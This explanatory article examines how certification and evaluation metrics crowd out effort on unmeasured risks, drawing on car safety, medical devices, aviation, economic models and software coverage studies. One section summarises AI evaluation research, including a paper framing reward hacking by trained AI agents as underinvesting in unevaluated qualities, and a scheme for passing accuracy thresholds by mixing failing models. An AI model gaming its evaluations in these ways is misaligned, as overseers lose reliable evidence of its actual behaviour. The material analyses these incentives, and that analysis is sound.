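# How certification incentives shape which AI failures engineers choose to measure

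## What certification is and what it asks engineers to measure

Certification is a formal finding, by a regulator or another authorised body, that a product or process meets stated requirements. Cars, airliners and most medical devices need certification before they reach customers. Consumer ratings and audits work similarly, because sales can depend on the result. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, crash-tested seven small SUVs on the passenger's side. All seven had its top rating, "good", for protecting the driver in the same kind of crash. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one did well enough to earn that rating for the passenger.

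Results like this one lead people to suspect, in cars and well beyond, that engineers measure what certification requires and pay less attention to failures outside the test. This is called crowding out, and it happens when effort that would otherwise have gone to a hard-to-measure risk goes to a certified metric instead. A certified metric is the quantity or checklist item that determines whether a product gets its certificate, clearance or rating. Crowding out is a plausible explanation for a gap in testing, but there can be others, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of who issues certificates and on what evidence.

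### Who issues the certificate

Under American law, the car maker certifies that a car meets all the federal safety standards that apply to it and attaches a label to the car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, has more than 60 such standards in force. It approves nothing in advance (NHTSA, 2020), but typically buys new cars that already carry the label and tests them. The manufacturer doesn't have to run the government's test. It can use simulation or engineering analysis instead, provided it takes "reasonable care" and the car would pass if the agency ran the official procedure. The official procedure still influences how manufacturers test. As early as 1971, the agency noted that companies normally set their own test conditions slightly harsher than the required level.

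In Europe, a car maker must first obtain type approval. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), this means that a national approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle meets the requirements. The authority designates a "technical service", such as a testing laboratory, to carry out the tests. The manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity for each car it builds to the approved type. According to the German car industry association, VDA, the older European procedure mainly tested prototypes before approval. The 2018 law also requires member states to spot-check models already on the market.

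Consumer ratings put pressure on carmakers to exceed the legal minimum. IIHS cannot keep a car off the road, but it publishes its grades and gives a Top Safety Pick award. After its 2016 crash tests, it considered making passenger protection a condition of that award.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most medical devices by comparing them with devices already legally on the market. Under this procedure, called 510(k) after a section of the statute, the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, called the predicate. FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* gives two ways to qualify, both of which require the same intended use as the predicate. In the first, the new device also has the same technological characteristics. In the second, the technology differs, but the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness,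 and the manufacturer's data must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Those data can come from patients or from bench tests of engineering performance, sterility or software. The agency usually decides within 90 days and does not typically inspect the factory beforehand.

Many of the riskiest devices instead need full premarket approval, and a novel device with no predicate can go through De Novo classification. Few submissions take these routes, so for most devices that go through review, the certified metric is similarity to an older product. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the agency received 4,151 510(k) submissions, 69 De Novo requests and 90 filings in the category that includes original premarket approval applications, according to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*.

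Aviation regulators issue one certificate for an aircraft's design and another for each aircraft built, and they delegate part of the work on both to the manufacturer's own staff. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. Delegation is long-established and extensive. *Aviation Safety* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, said that outside designees perform 90 percent of certification activities. GAO counted this as a strength because it let the FAA keep its limited staff for the most safety-critical work, such as new and complex designs, and spared companies delays.

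Countries differ in how closely their regulators check delegated work. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress asked GAO to compare the American and European systems. *Aircraft Certification* (GAO, 2022) found that FAA reviewers check whether a manufacturer's file is complete and look at compliance decisions in high-risk areas, but do not customarily review the technical basis for those decisions independently. Officials at the European agency said their engineers do evaluate it. GAO studied policies and procedures, and could not tell whether the difference affects safety.

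A regulator can also take back powers it has delegated. The FAA took back from Boeing the power to issue airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and government inspectors issued the certificates in alternate weeks. After the two sides reached similar findings, the agency let Boeing resume issuing them for all planes of both models in July 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). That decision covers final checks on finished planes, not the approval of designs.

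### Why certifiers prefer narrow metrics

Certifiers want repeatable metrics. US law requires car safety standards to be stated in objective terms, and NHTSA wants compliance to rest on instrument readings rather than opinion, so that results agree across laboratories. The agency designs its procedures to represent real driving conditions and also to control the variables that make a result less objective. These aims conflict. For example, a crash test with one dummy, one barrier and one speed is repeatable because it leaves out most of what varies between real crashes.

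Cost further limits what gets measured. A ratings body that wrecks a new car in every test cannot test every configuration, and IIHS had a sensible reason for choosing the driver's side: every car on the road has a driver, and many carry no passenger. Cost matters to regulators too. NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2016) lists reducing the cost and time of lengthy government testing as one advantage of self-certification.

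The metric must also hold up in a dispute. A federal standard requires seat-belt anchorages to withstand a pull that rises to 3,000 pounds over thirty seconds and then stays there for ten more. The tester applies the pull through a block that represents a human pelvis, but the standard did not specify the block's position. Chrysler set it against the seat back, and its cars passed. A laboratory working for NHTSA set it further forward, and a rear anchorage failed at 2,829 pounds. Chrysler repeated the forward test and got similar results. NHTSA ordered a recall of about 91,000 cars, but the D.C. Circuit ruled against it in *United States of America v. Chrysler Corporation* (1998), holding that the agency had never given fair notice of the position it now required.

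NHTSA had relied on a general policy: where a standard leaves a test condition open, the car must pass at every setting, because a belt could be at any setting in a crash. That is a reasonable way to think about safety, and the court found it far too general to enforce. An agency that wants to win the next case will write down exactly where the block goes. Once it has, every manufacturer knows which position counts. (American law does keep another route open. NHTSA can seek a recall for a safety defect even in a car that meets every standard, though it alleged no such defect in Chrysler's cars.)

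Engineers distinguish verification, checking that a system meets its written requirements, from validation, checking that those requirements are the right ones. The Chrysler litigation was almost entirely about verification. The judges mentioned validation only in passing, when they remarked that the agency's preferred position simulated a real crash no better than Chrysler's did. Certification leans towards verification for the same reason the court did, because both sides can cite a written requirement. A narrow metric therefore tends to leave out conditions that nobody specified, and harms that take years to appear or depend on how a particular surgeon or pilot behaves.

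### The vocabulary of AI testing

A frontier model is among the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer usually publishes it with a system card, a report of the model's test results and known risks. Some of the tests measure capability, meaning what the model can do when pushed, such as whether it can break into a computer network when a tester asks it to and switches off its safeguards. Others measure propensity, meaning what the model tends to do in ordinary use, such as whether it lies to a user about work it failed to finish. A single success demonstrates a capability, but it is much harder to show that a model lacks a bad propensity, because the behaviour may be rare or may depend on circumstances the tester never set up.

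In a third-party evaluation, an outside organization tests a developer's model or practices. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

In other industries, evaluations check a product against a standard that experts have already agreed on. In AI, according to Abdu and Jacobs (2026) in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, the evaluations come first and stand in for the standard, and the companies that build the models are among the main designers of the tests. Because there is little consensus about which test suits which purpose, a developer can choose tests strategically. Abdu and Jacobs are critics of self-regulation, but their point that evaluations came before standards does not depend on that view. As an example of missing validation, they note that OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the bar exam, which is not the same as being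 able to practise law. The field's certified metrics are still new because formal requirements, such as the obligations in the EU's AI Act, have only begun to arrive. Developers of general-purpose models can show they meet those obligations by following a voluntary Code of Practice.

### Why a failure goes unmeasured

People readily blame certification when a product fails in a way nobody tested, and sometimes they are right. The SUVs may be an example of crowding out, and part of the evidence comes from IIHS itself. Its chief research officer said the institute had encouraged manufacturers to focus on the driver's side in the short term if that let them improve more vehicles quickly.

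Gaming means raising a test score without making the improvement the test was meant to show. For several years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them, so the scores were false. Crowding out is different because the score can be accurate, as it was for the SUVs, which did protect their drivers.

A blind spot is a risk that nobody measured because nobody had thought of it or knew how to measure it, regardless of incentives. For example, the US test of electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, uses a machine to turn the steering wheel in a precise pattern. When Google asked how the rules would apply to a car without a steering wheel, NHTSA had no way to run its own test on such a car, through no neglect by any manufacturer.

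The remaining case is a risk that people know about and want to measure but cannot yet measure well. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that it is hard to learn fully what bad behaviours an AI system is capable of without deploying it broadly to users. The claim is credible, but it comes from an interested party, and Abdu and Jacobs read the testimony as a case for delaying regulation.

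These categories can overlap. A risk may stay hard to measure for decades because no certificate ever gave anyone a reason to build the instrument. The difficulty is then real, but it also results partly from crowding out, so a company's statement that "no good test exists" does not show that certification played no part.

### Three questions for any suspected case

An internal memo, an earlier accident, or an existing test that somebody could have run at modest cost can show that an unmeasured failure was known or knowable at the time. Without such evidence, the failure looks like a blind spot. Hindsight can make the evidence seem stronger than it was, because a warning that investigators find after a disaster may have been filed among hundreds of others that came to nothing.

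Budgets and staff hours would be the best evidence of whether effort followed the certified metric, but companies seldom publish them. The hardware is often more useful, because it can show whether engineers reinforced the part of a structure that the test loads and left its counterpart alone.

The hardest of the three questions is whether the effort would have gone elsewhere without the certificate, because nobody can observe what engineers would have done. A manufacturer with no driver-side test to pass might have strengthened both sides of the car, or neither. If neither, the test helped drivers without reducing protection for passengers. Researchers can partly answer the question by comparing products before and after a rule changes, or under different rules in different places. The European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* lists many candidates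 for the second kind of comparison. For instance, protection for pedestrians' heads and legs has been compulsory for new European car types since December 2005, while the US regulator proposed a rule only in September 2024. Such a comparison can show that a requirement attracts effort, but showing that it drew effort away from another risk requires measuring that risk too, often years later and with a test that did not exist when the engineers made their choices.

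## The economics of paying for the measurable part of a job

Economists have a standard model of how rewarding one task affects another that nobody can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built it in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, partly to explain why so many employees earn a fixed wage even when their employer could measure some of their output. One of their examples was a dispute over paying teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the test. The two sides could both be right, because incentive pay affects what people work on as well as how hard they work.

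Certification has a similar structure. The regulator or ratings body corresponds to the school, the manufacturer to the teacher, and the certified metric to the test score. The reward is whatever the certificate brings, such as extra sales or permission to sell at all.

### Two tasks, one of them measured

In the model, a principal (the school) pays an agent (the teacher), who divides effort between two tasks. The principal can measure only task 1, and only with some error. The agent receives a fixed sum plus a reward, a1, for each unit of measured performance. Equation 7 in Holmstrom and Milgrom gives the reward that produces the largest combined gain for the two parties:

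a1 = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / [1 + r·s²·(C11 − C12²/C22)]

B1 and B2 are the benefits to the principal of one more unit of effort on task 1 and task 2. C is the agent's private cost of effort. C11 is the rate at which the cost of another unit of effort on task 1 rises as the agent does more of it, and C22 is the same rate for task 2. C12 is the amount by which a unit of effort on one task raises the cost of the next unit on the other. The agent's risk aversion is r, and the variance of the measurement error on task 1 is s².

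The numerator is the value of one more unit of measured work, minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Task 2 earns the agent nothing, so the agent works on it only until its marginal cost reaches zero, beyond which more work would be a burden. One more unit of task 1 raises that marginal cost by C12, so the agent cuts task 2 by C12/C22 to bring it back to zero. The denominator is a discount for noise, because pay that depends on an unreliable measure makes the agent's income risky, and the principal has to compensate the agent for that risk.

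Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for measured tasks that compete with it. A principal can encourage a task by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for competing tasks, but only the second method is possible if nobody can measure the task.

This argument depends on the agent doing some unmeasured work without extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a limit and will do that much for a fixed wage. In a company, fear of lawsuits, concern for reputation and engineers' professional pride could have the same effect.

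### A worked example with test budgets

Suppose the cost of effort is C = ½x² + ½y² + c·x·y, where x and y are extra effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, counted from the one unit that the agent gives freely to each. Then C11 and C22 equal 1, and C12 equals c. If the test has no measurement error, the formula becomes a1 = B1 − c·B2, and the agent responds with x = a1/(1 − c²) and y = −c·x.

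One unit is 100 days of testing. Without the new certificate, a company spends 100 days on a hazard the certificate would cover and 100 days on one it would not. The table gives the best reward and the company's response when B1 is 1.

| Interaction between tasks (c) | Value of unmeasured work (B2) | Best reward (a1) | Days on certified test | Days on other hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (they compete) | 1 | 0.5 | 167 | 67 |
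| 0.5 (they compete) | 2 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 (independent) | 1 | 1 | 200 | 100 |
| −0.5 (they help each other) | 1 | 1.5 | 300 | 200 |

In the first row, the certificate reduces work on the other hazard by a third but is still worth having. Total testing rises from 200 to 233 days, and the public gains 0.33 units of benefit at an extra cost to the company of 0.17. But if a regulator ignored the displacement and set the reward at 1, the full value of the measured work, the company would spend 233 days on the certified test and only 33 on the other hazard. Benefit and cost would both rise by 0.67, leaving no net gain.

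When the unmeasured work is worth twice as much, the best reward is zero. A reward of 0.5 would move the company to 167 and 67 days, but the 67 days gained on measured work would be worth no more than the 33 lost on unmeasured work, so the company would bear the extra cost for nothing. If B2 were higher still, the formula would give a negative reward, which means paying for bad test results. That is unworkable if the agent can lower its score at no cost, so the best reward would then be zero. Measurement error can only weaken the reward. With r·s² equal to 1, the best reward in the first row falls from 0.5 to 0.29.

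In the last row c is negative, so the tasks are complements, meaning that work on one makes the other easier. For example, a computer model of a car body built for the certified crash test might also make it easier to study crashes that no test covers. The best reward is higher than the direct value of the measured work because it also encourages unmeasured work.

The best reward depends as much on how many days the company would have spent on the uncertified hazard without a certificate as on how the tasks interact. The same question came up with the small SUVs. If the company would have spent no days on that hazard, the certificate has no work to displace, and the best reward goes back to 1 even when the tasks compete.

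Displacement is most severe when both tasks draw on the same pool of attention and the agent does not mind how to divide it. If only the measured task is rewarded, the agent then puts no effort into the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this case to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to observe. A contractor chasing the bonus would skimp on courtesy and attention to detail. Commercial building contracts often include such clauses, which they attribute to the work being more standardised, so the buyer can specify and check its quality.

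Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest two ways around the problem. One is to split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones. A company might do this by giving uncertified hazards to a separate team whose budget does not depend on passing the test. The other is to make the agent bear the unmeasured result. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 percent of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. Because the franchisee owns the long-term value of the restaurant, they have a reason to protect it that a manager paid by sales would lack. Holmstrom and Milgrom already had this evidence when they published, so it supports their model less than a successful prediction would.

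### When the reward is a pass mark

In the model, the reward grows with every point of measured performance. But under most certificates, a product that just fails gets nothing, and one that passes easily gets no more than one that barely passes. Companies therefore have a strong reason to pass and little reason to exceed the passing standard.

The US government's Energy Star label goes to refrigerators that use a set percentage less electricity than the legal maximum. That percentage was 10 until 2004, then 15, then 20 from April 2008. In *Bunching with the Stars*, Houde (2022) found that manufacturers' models clustered at the legal maximum and exactly at the label's requirement. Few models did better than the label required, except when the government had announced a stricter requirement. Manufacturers then brought out models that met it within the year and discontinued the ones that no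 longer qualified. Certified models sold for 1 to 6 percent more. Houde (2018) argued in *The Incidence of Coarse Certification* that a coarse label can discourage products of much higher quality than it requires.

Car makers target thresholds just as precisely. Under the US Gas Guzzler Tax, a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon owes $4,500 and one rated at 14.4 owes $5,400. In *Car Notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2010) found more cars just on the lower-tax side of such steps than chance would produce, and models with higher sales were more likely to be there. Cars also clustered just above the rounding point when the only reward was a higher number on the window sticker, which rounds 29.49 down to 29 and 29.50 up to 30. When Canada introduced stepped taxes and rebates in March 2007, which apparently surprised the industry, manufacturers modified cars that were close to a step.

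These studies show that companies can hit a threshold and do so on purpose. Neither was designed to measure whether that effort reduced the companies' work on unrelated risks.

A pass mark can even limit the damage. Suppose that in the example with c = 0.5 the certificate requires 150 days' worth of work on the measured hazard. A company that aims to pass exactly will cut the other hazard by 25 days, whether the certificate is worth a little more than the cost of passing or a fortune. Raising the requirement to 200 days would double the cut. The height of the line determines the displacement, and the size of the prize matters only for whether the company tries to pass. (Noise complicates this. A company unsure of its score will add a safety margin, and a bigger prize justifies a bigger margin.)

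### Goodhart's law covers several different failures

People often discuss these problems as examples of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. People now apply the term to almost any measure that goes wrong. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms, which is useful here because each one leaves different evidence.

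In the simplest variant, called regressional, a score is true quality plus random error. The products with the best scores are partly good and partly lucky, so they tend to do worse on a repeat of the same test, even though nobody has shifted effort or cheated. In another variant, called extremal, a measure works in the ordinary range and fails beyond it, as when an instrument reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

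People judged by a measure can also game it. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her students the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating. A test with questions she had not seen would have exposed the cheating.

All these checks can miss crowding out, because the loss appears only when somebody measures something else. Keeping test questions secret therefore works well against gaming but poorly against crowding out.

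A simulation gives some support for this distinction. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) models AI developers, customers, funders and a regulator responding to 13 benchmarks, or standard tests, over 40 rounds. Withholding the test items and their weighting narrowed the gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction on most benchmarks, but widened it on a few. Dave and colleagues set the simulated benchmarks to give more weight to reasoning and coding than users need, a mismatch that secrecy alone does not correct. They present their results as hypotheses to test on real markets.

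### Recent models of AI evaluation and regulation

Several recent papers apply this reasoning to AI, and their conclusions depend heavily on what they assume about effort. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that a trained AI agent will put too little effort into any quality its evaluation leaves out. In their version, the developer is the principal and the AI system is the agent. The agent has a fixed budget of effort, so any effort it adds to one task comes out of another, whereas the company in the worked example could expand its total testing from 200 to 233 days.

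The assumption of a fixed budget is reasonable for a test laboratory in the month before a launch, but much less so over several years, when a company can hire people. Wang and Huang also accept that the distortion weakens when the same effort improves both evaluated and unevaluated qualities.

Their second result concerns how much there is to measure. An AI agent that can use 10 tools has 45 pairs of tools, and one that can use 20 has 190. If a constant share of those pairs have their own ways of failing, doubling the number of tools roughly quadruples the testing needed, and an evaluation budget that grows more slowly will cover a shrinking share of it. That would leave more unmeasured work for a certificate to draw effort away from, though the unmeasured work would grow even without a certificate.

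Which harms an auditor checks can matter more than whether displacement occurs. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an auditor who receives statistics about an AI system's harms, with noise added to protect the people in the data, and who can follow up on only some of them. The developer works to reduce the harm that the audit is likely to detect. The paper's example has three harms, one weighted three times as heavily as each of the others, and their weighted total is 5 if the developer does nothing.

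If the auditor divides its attention equally among the three harms, the total falls to 4.19. If it concentrates on the most important harm, the developer more than doubles its effort there and nearly abandons the other two, yet the total falls further, to 3.97. By the same arithmetic, concentrating on one of the lesser harms would give 4.50. Both concentrated audits crowd out effort on the other harms, but only the one aimed at a lesser harm does worse than equal attention. All three audits do better than no audit, but that is because this developer makes no effort without an incentive.

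A requirement can also shift work between companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a general-purpose developer whose product a specialist firm adapts. In its simplest example, the finished product reaches a safety level of 0.5 with no regulation. Imposing a minimum of 0.49 on the specialist alone lowers that level to 0.49. The general-purpose developer cuts its safety spending because it knows the specialist must make up the difference to sell anything. Suitable minimums on both firms can raise safety and leave both better off, because each can then count on the other's investment.

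Laufer and colleagues also vary how safety work interacts with performance work. When doing both together costs less than doing them separately, and the law sets a minimum for both firms, the firms exceed the required level of safety. So bunching at the minimum is not inevitable either, and depends on whether extra safety work helps with something else the company wants.

Adding more items to the checklist creates another difficulty, because a provider may be able to pass by combining models that each fail. Suppose a rule demands more than 70 percent accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model scores 90 and 60, another scores 60 and 90, and both fail. A provider that sends each request to one of the two at random will average 75 for both groups and pass, without having improved either model. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proves that a rule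 can deter every non-compliant provider and keep every compliant one only if every random mixture of failing systems also fails. Checklists of separate thresholds usually don't meet that condition.

One workaround from Singh and colleagues is to regulate a weighted average of the groups' accuracy. This satisfies the condition, but a good result for one group can then offset a bad result for the other. The rule becomes easier to enforce but less informative, as a seat-belt standard does when the regulator fixes one position for the test block. Singh and colleagues also account for noise, since a model that fails on one sample of test cases may pass on the next. They propose charging each provider an entry fee that it can expect to recover only if its system complies. The scheme does not cover harms that leave no trace in the test evidence.

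### What would count against the model

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the principal knows what both tasks are worth and can set the reward at any level. Regulators often have neither advantage. The value of permission to sell a car or a medical device depends on the market, and it may be far above the model's optimal reward. The model also leaves out risks that nobody has thought of. Nobody is putting effort into those risks, so certification can't draw effort away from them.

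Certified and unmeasured work are complements when work on the certified metric lowers the company's cost of doing the unmeasured work. In that case, certification should not harm the unmeasured work, and a stronger reward should increase it. An excessive reward could still waste money, but it would not reduce attention to the unmeasured risk. Whether the two are complements depends on the company's costs rather than on what passengers need, since two kinds of protection may both be essential to a passenger and still compete for the same engineers.

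Before looking at the outcome, a researcher testing this model has to classify the tasks as complements, which share equipment, data and design knowledge, or substitutes, which compete for staff and time on the test rig. Otherwise the researcher can explain any decline afterwards by saying the tasks must have been substitutes, and no result could count against the model. If protection against an unmeasured risk fell after certification even though the tasks were clearly complements and nothing else had changed, the model would be wrong about that case. It would also count against the model if companies under strong certification pressure, with tasks that clearly compete, kept up their work on risks that certification does not reward.

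Whether two tests are substitutes or complements can change over time. Tests that compete for one laboratory this year may be complements over a decade, once the company has built better simulations and trained more people. A study done soon after a rule takes effect could therefore find harm that a later study would not. Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher can change the reward while the job stays much the same, as one team did with the pay of pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

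## Experiments on coverage targets and on auditors' pay

Software testing allows an even tighter experiment than the one in Gujarat, because a researcher can plant faults in a program and count how many each set of tests finds. When certifying aircraft, regulators judge the testing of airborne software partly by its coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests exercise. The industry standard DO-178B and its successor, DO-178C, require a strict form called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for software whose failure could prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely.

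### How MC/DC works

A decision is a logical expression in a program that comes out true or false, such as "A and (B or C)". A, B and C are its conditions. To reach full MC/DC, the tests must use every entry and exit point of the program, produce both outcomes of every decision, and make every condition both true and false. They must also show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision while the other conditions stay the same. (A common variant lets the others change too, as long as they cannot affect the outcome.)

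Testing every combination of conditions is more thorough than MC/DC, but it takes too long when an expression has many conditions. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) cites an analysis of five airborne systems that found expressions with 36 or more conditions. Thirty-six independent conditions have about 69 billion combinations, which would take almost 22 years to test at 100 per second. MC/DC can require as few as 37 tests for an expression of that size.

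NASA's *Multi-condition Software Requirements* gives a small example. If the mode is STANDBY and the status is either ENABLED or ACTIVE, the software must store the current time. This has the form "A and (B or C)", with eight possible combinations, and four are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A: mode is STANDBY | B: status is ENABLED | C: status is ACTIVE | Store the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | false | no |
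| 2 | true | true | false | yes |
| 3 | true | false | true | yes |
| 4 | false | false | true | no |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in B, and they have different outcomes. The same is true of tests 1 and 3, which differ only in C, and tests 3 and 4, which differ only in A. Tests 2 and 3 would fail if the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", and test 3 would fail if the programmer had left out C.

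Now suppose the software should store the time only while the clock is working, but the requirement's writers forgot to say so. The programmer implements the requirement as written. A tester runs the four tests with a working clock, all four pass, and coverage is 100 percent. But the software will store a false time whenever the clock fails. If the requirement had included this condition, the decision would be "A and D and (B or C)", and full coverage would need at least five tests, including one with a broken clock. The coverage score gives the tester no reason to write that test, because it counts only the conditions in the code.

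The result can differ if the requirement does mention the clock and the programmer overlooks it. A tester who works from the requirement will try a broken clock and find the mistake, but one who works from the code will not. For this reason, Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage is a measure, not a method of testing. Under DO-178B, engineers write their tests from the requirements, run them, and only then measure coverage. When some code remains untested, they look for the reason, which may be a missing test, a missing requirement or code that the program doesn't need. Tests written from the code just to raise the score do not meet the standard's objective.

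### Coverage as a target and as a check

Tools can now automatically generate tests that satisfy a coverage requirement. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues thought it inevitable that some testers would use these tools to save time. They studied how well the generated tests work on seven systems. Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, supplied two parts of a cockpit display and two parts of a flight guidance system. The other three were a NASA model of a space shuttle docking with the International Space Station and the prescription and alarm parts of an infusion pump.

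For each system, Gay and colleagues made 250 faulty versions, each with one small error such as a wrong operator. They built sets of tests, called suites, in two ways. The first used coverage as the target, with a program searching for inputs that would satisfy each item of the coverage requirement. The second used coverage as a check. They generated 1,000 random tests, went through them in random order and kept each one that added coverage. They made 50 suites of each kind for every system and coverage criterion, and paired each suite with a purely random one of the same length.

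The table gives the median percentage of planted faults that the suites found when the criterion was MC/DC and the tester could see only the program's outputs, as is usual in practice.

| System | MC/DC as target | Random, same length | MC/DC as check | Random, same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8 | 93.4 | 89.7 | 87.7 |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 76.6 |
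| Cockpit display, part 1 | 18.6 | 36.0 | 34.7 | 34.3 |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 90.9 | 88.1 |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Infusion pump, prescriptions | 31.6 | 11.3 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5 | 14.6 | 15.0 | 14.6 |

On all four avionics systems, tests that targeted MC/DC found fewer faults than random tests. Using MC/DC as a check gave a small improvement on three of them, and the difference on the first part of the display could be due to chance.

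The targeted tests did poorly because they were short and left most inputs at zero or false. They exercised each condition, as MC/DC requires, but the errors they triggered often disappeared inside the program before reaching an output. When Gay and colleagues also let the tester see every internal variable, the targeted tests for the first part of the display found 88.6 percent of the faults instead of 18.6 percent.

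On the other three systems, targeting MC/DC helped a great deal. Much of the docking software runs only after a particular sequence of events, which random inputs hardly ever produce. All 1,000 random tests together met only 49 percent of its MC/DC requirements, so choosing among them could not help much. (A tester who saw that score would at least know that about half of the requirements were still unmet.)

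Targeting the coverage metric therefore hurt testing where random tests already reached nearly all the code, and helped where there was little useful testing to replace.

Gay and colleagues also tried a stricter criterion they had helped develop, observable MC/DC, which requires the effect of each condition to reach an output. When only the outputs were visible, suites targeting it found more planted faults than random suites on all seven systems. On the first part of the display, the score rose from 18.6 to 90.5 percent. Using a metric closer to what testers care about removed most of the problem, although the tests are harder to generate and take more resources.

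The results were less encouraging for real faults. The infusion pump programs came with ten faults that the developers had introduced in an earlier version, and most were omissions. For example, the pump could start an infusion with an empty drug reservoir, and it could not handle simultaneous requests to start and cancel an infusion. Coverage counts only code that exists, so it cannot measure omissions like these or the missing clock condition.

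In the prescription program, a median of 1.8 percent of the tests that targeted MC/DC failed, meaning they exposed a problem, compared with 27.3 percent of random tests. Observable MC/DC did better there, but in the alarm program only 40.4 percent of its tests failed, compared with 94.4 percent of random tests. These figures are weaker evidence than the counts of planted faults, because many failing tests can expose the same fault. In the alarm program, most failures came from a single fault that random inputs triggered almost every time.

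### Larger programs and human testers

Unlike engineers, automated test generators have no professional pride or fear of an accident, and they stop as soon as they meet the coverage requirement. Gay and colleagues therefore show how little a coverage score guarantees when nothing else guides the testing. Their results do not show how much a coverage requirement changes people's behaviour.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) drew 31,000 random test suites of various sizes from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs of up to 724,000 lines. Suites with higher coverage generally found more planted faults, but largely because they contained more tests.

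In Joda Time, a library for handling dates, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was at least 0.80 across all test suites, but close to zero among suites of the same size. The drop was smaller in Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents. The correlation between coverage and the total share of faults found fell there from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and type of coverage.

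Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than the share of program statements that the tests ran. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding undertested code but is a poor target, and that aviation's MC/DC requirement may raise costs without necessarily raising quality. However, the strictest measure they used was similar to MC/DC but not identical to it.

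Holmes later criticised this method with Chen, Gopinath and other colleagues in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). They point out that developers do not aim for a fixed number of tests. Developers may add tests to increase coverage, which makes the suite larger and better at finding faults. Comparing only suites of equal size would then hide part of the benefit of pursuing coverage.

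Chen and colleagues ran their own comparison on 231 real faults in Java programs. They picked from the developers' existing tests at random, keeping a test only if it added coverage. On average, these selections were more likely to catch the fault than the same number of tests picked purely at random. But when they took a suite that had caught a fault and removed the tests it didn't need to keep its coverage, the smaller suite was often much less likely to catch the fault, so some of the removed tests had been useful even though they added no coverage.

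People can also use coverage as the aviation standard intends. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite Software*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) first tested the program that controls a small scientific satellite's orientation against its specification, then measured MC/DC and wrote more tests to fill the gaps in coverage.

The extra work uncovered an important error in how the program recorded the position of the satellite's solar paddles. Programmers had replaced a single value for all the paddles with a separate value for each, but parts of the code still checked the old one. As a result, the program used the wrong figures for the satellite's weight distribution when the paddles were open. The effect was too small to notice in the first round of tests. MC/DC exposed the error because it requires each condition to be true in some tests and false in others,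 and one condition could not be made to take both values.

Dupuy and Leveson also found features in the code that the specification did not mention, such as a check for implausible voltage readings. A coverage check can therefore reveal an omission in the requirements if a programmer has already dealt with it in the code, but it cannot reveal the missing clock condition, which appears in neither the requirements nor the code.

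The coverage work took about 40 percent of the total testing time. If that is typical, MC/DC takes enough time to crowd out other testing. Hayhurst and Veerhusen report in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that many developers in an industry survey called its cost exorbitant. But Dupuy and Leveson had no second team spending the same time on other tests, so they cannot show whether those tests would have found more. They also studied only one program, which they say is too little for firm conclusions.

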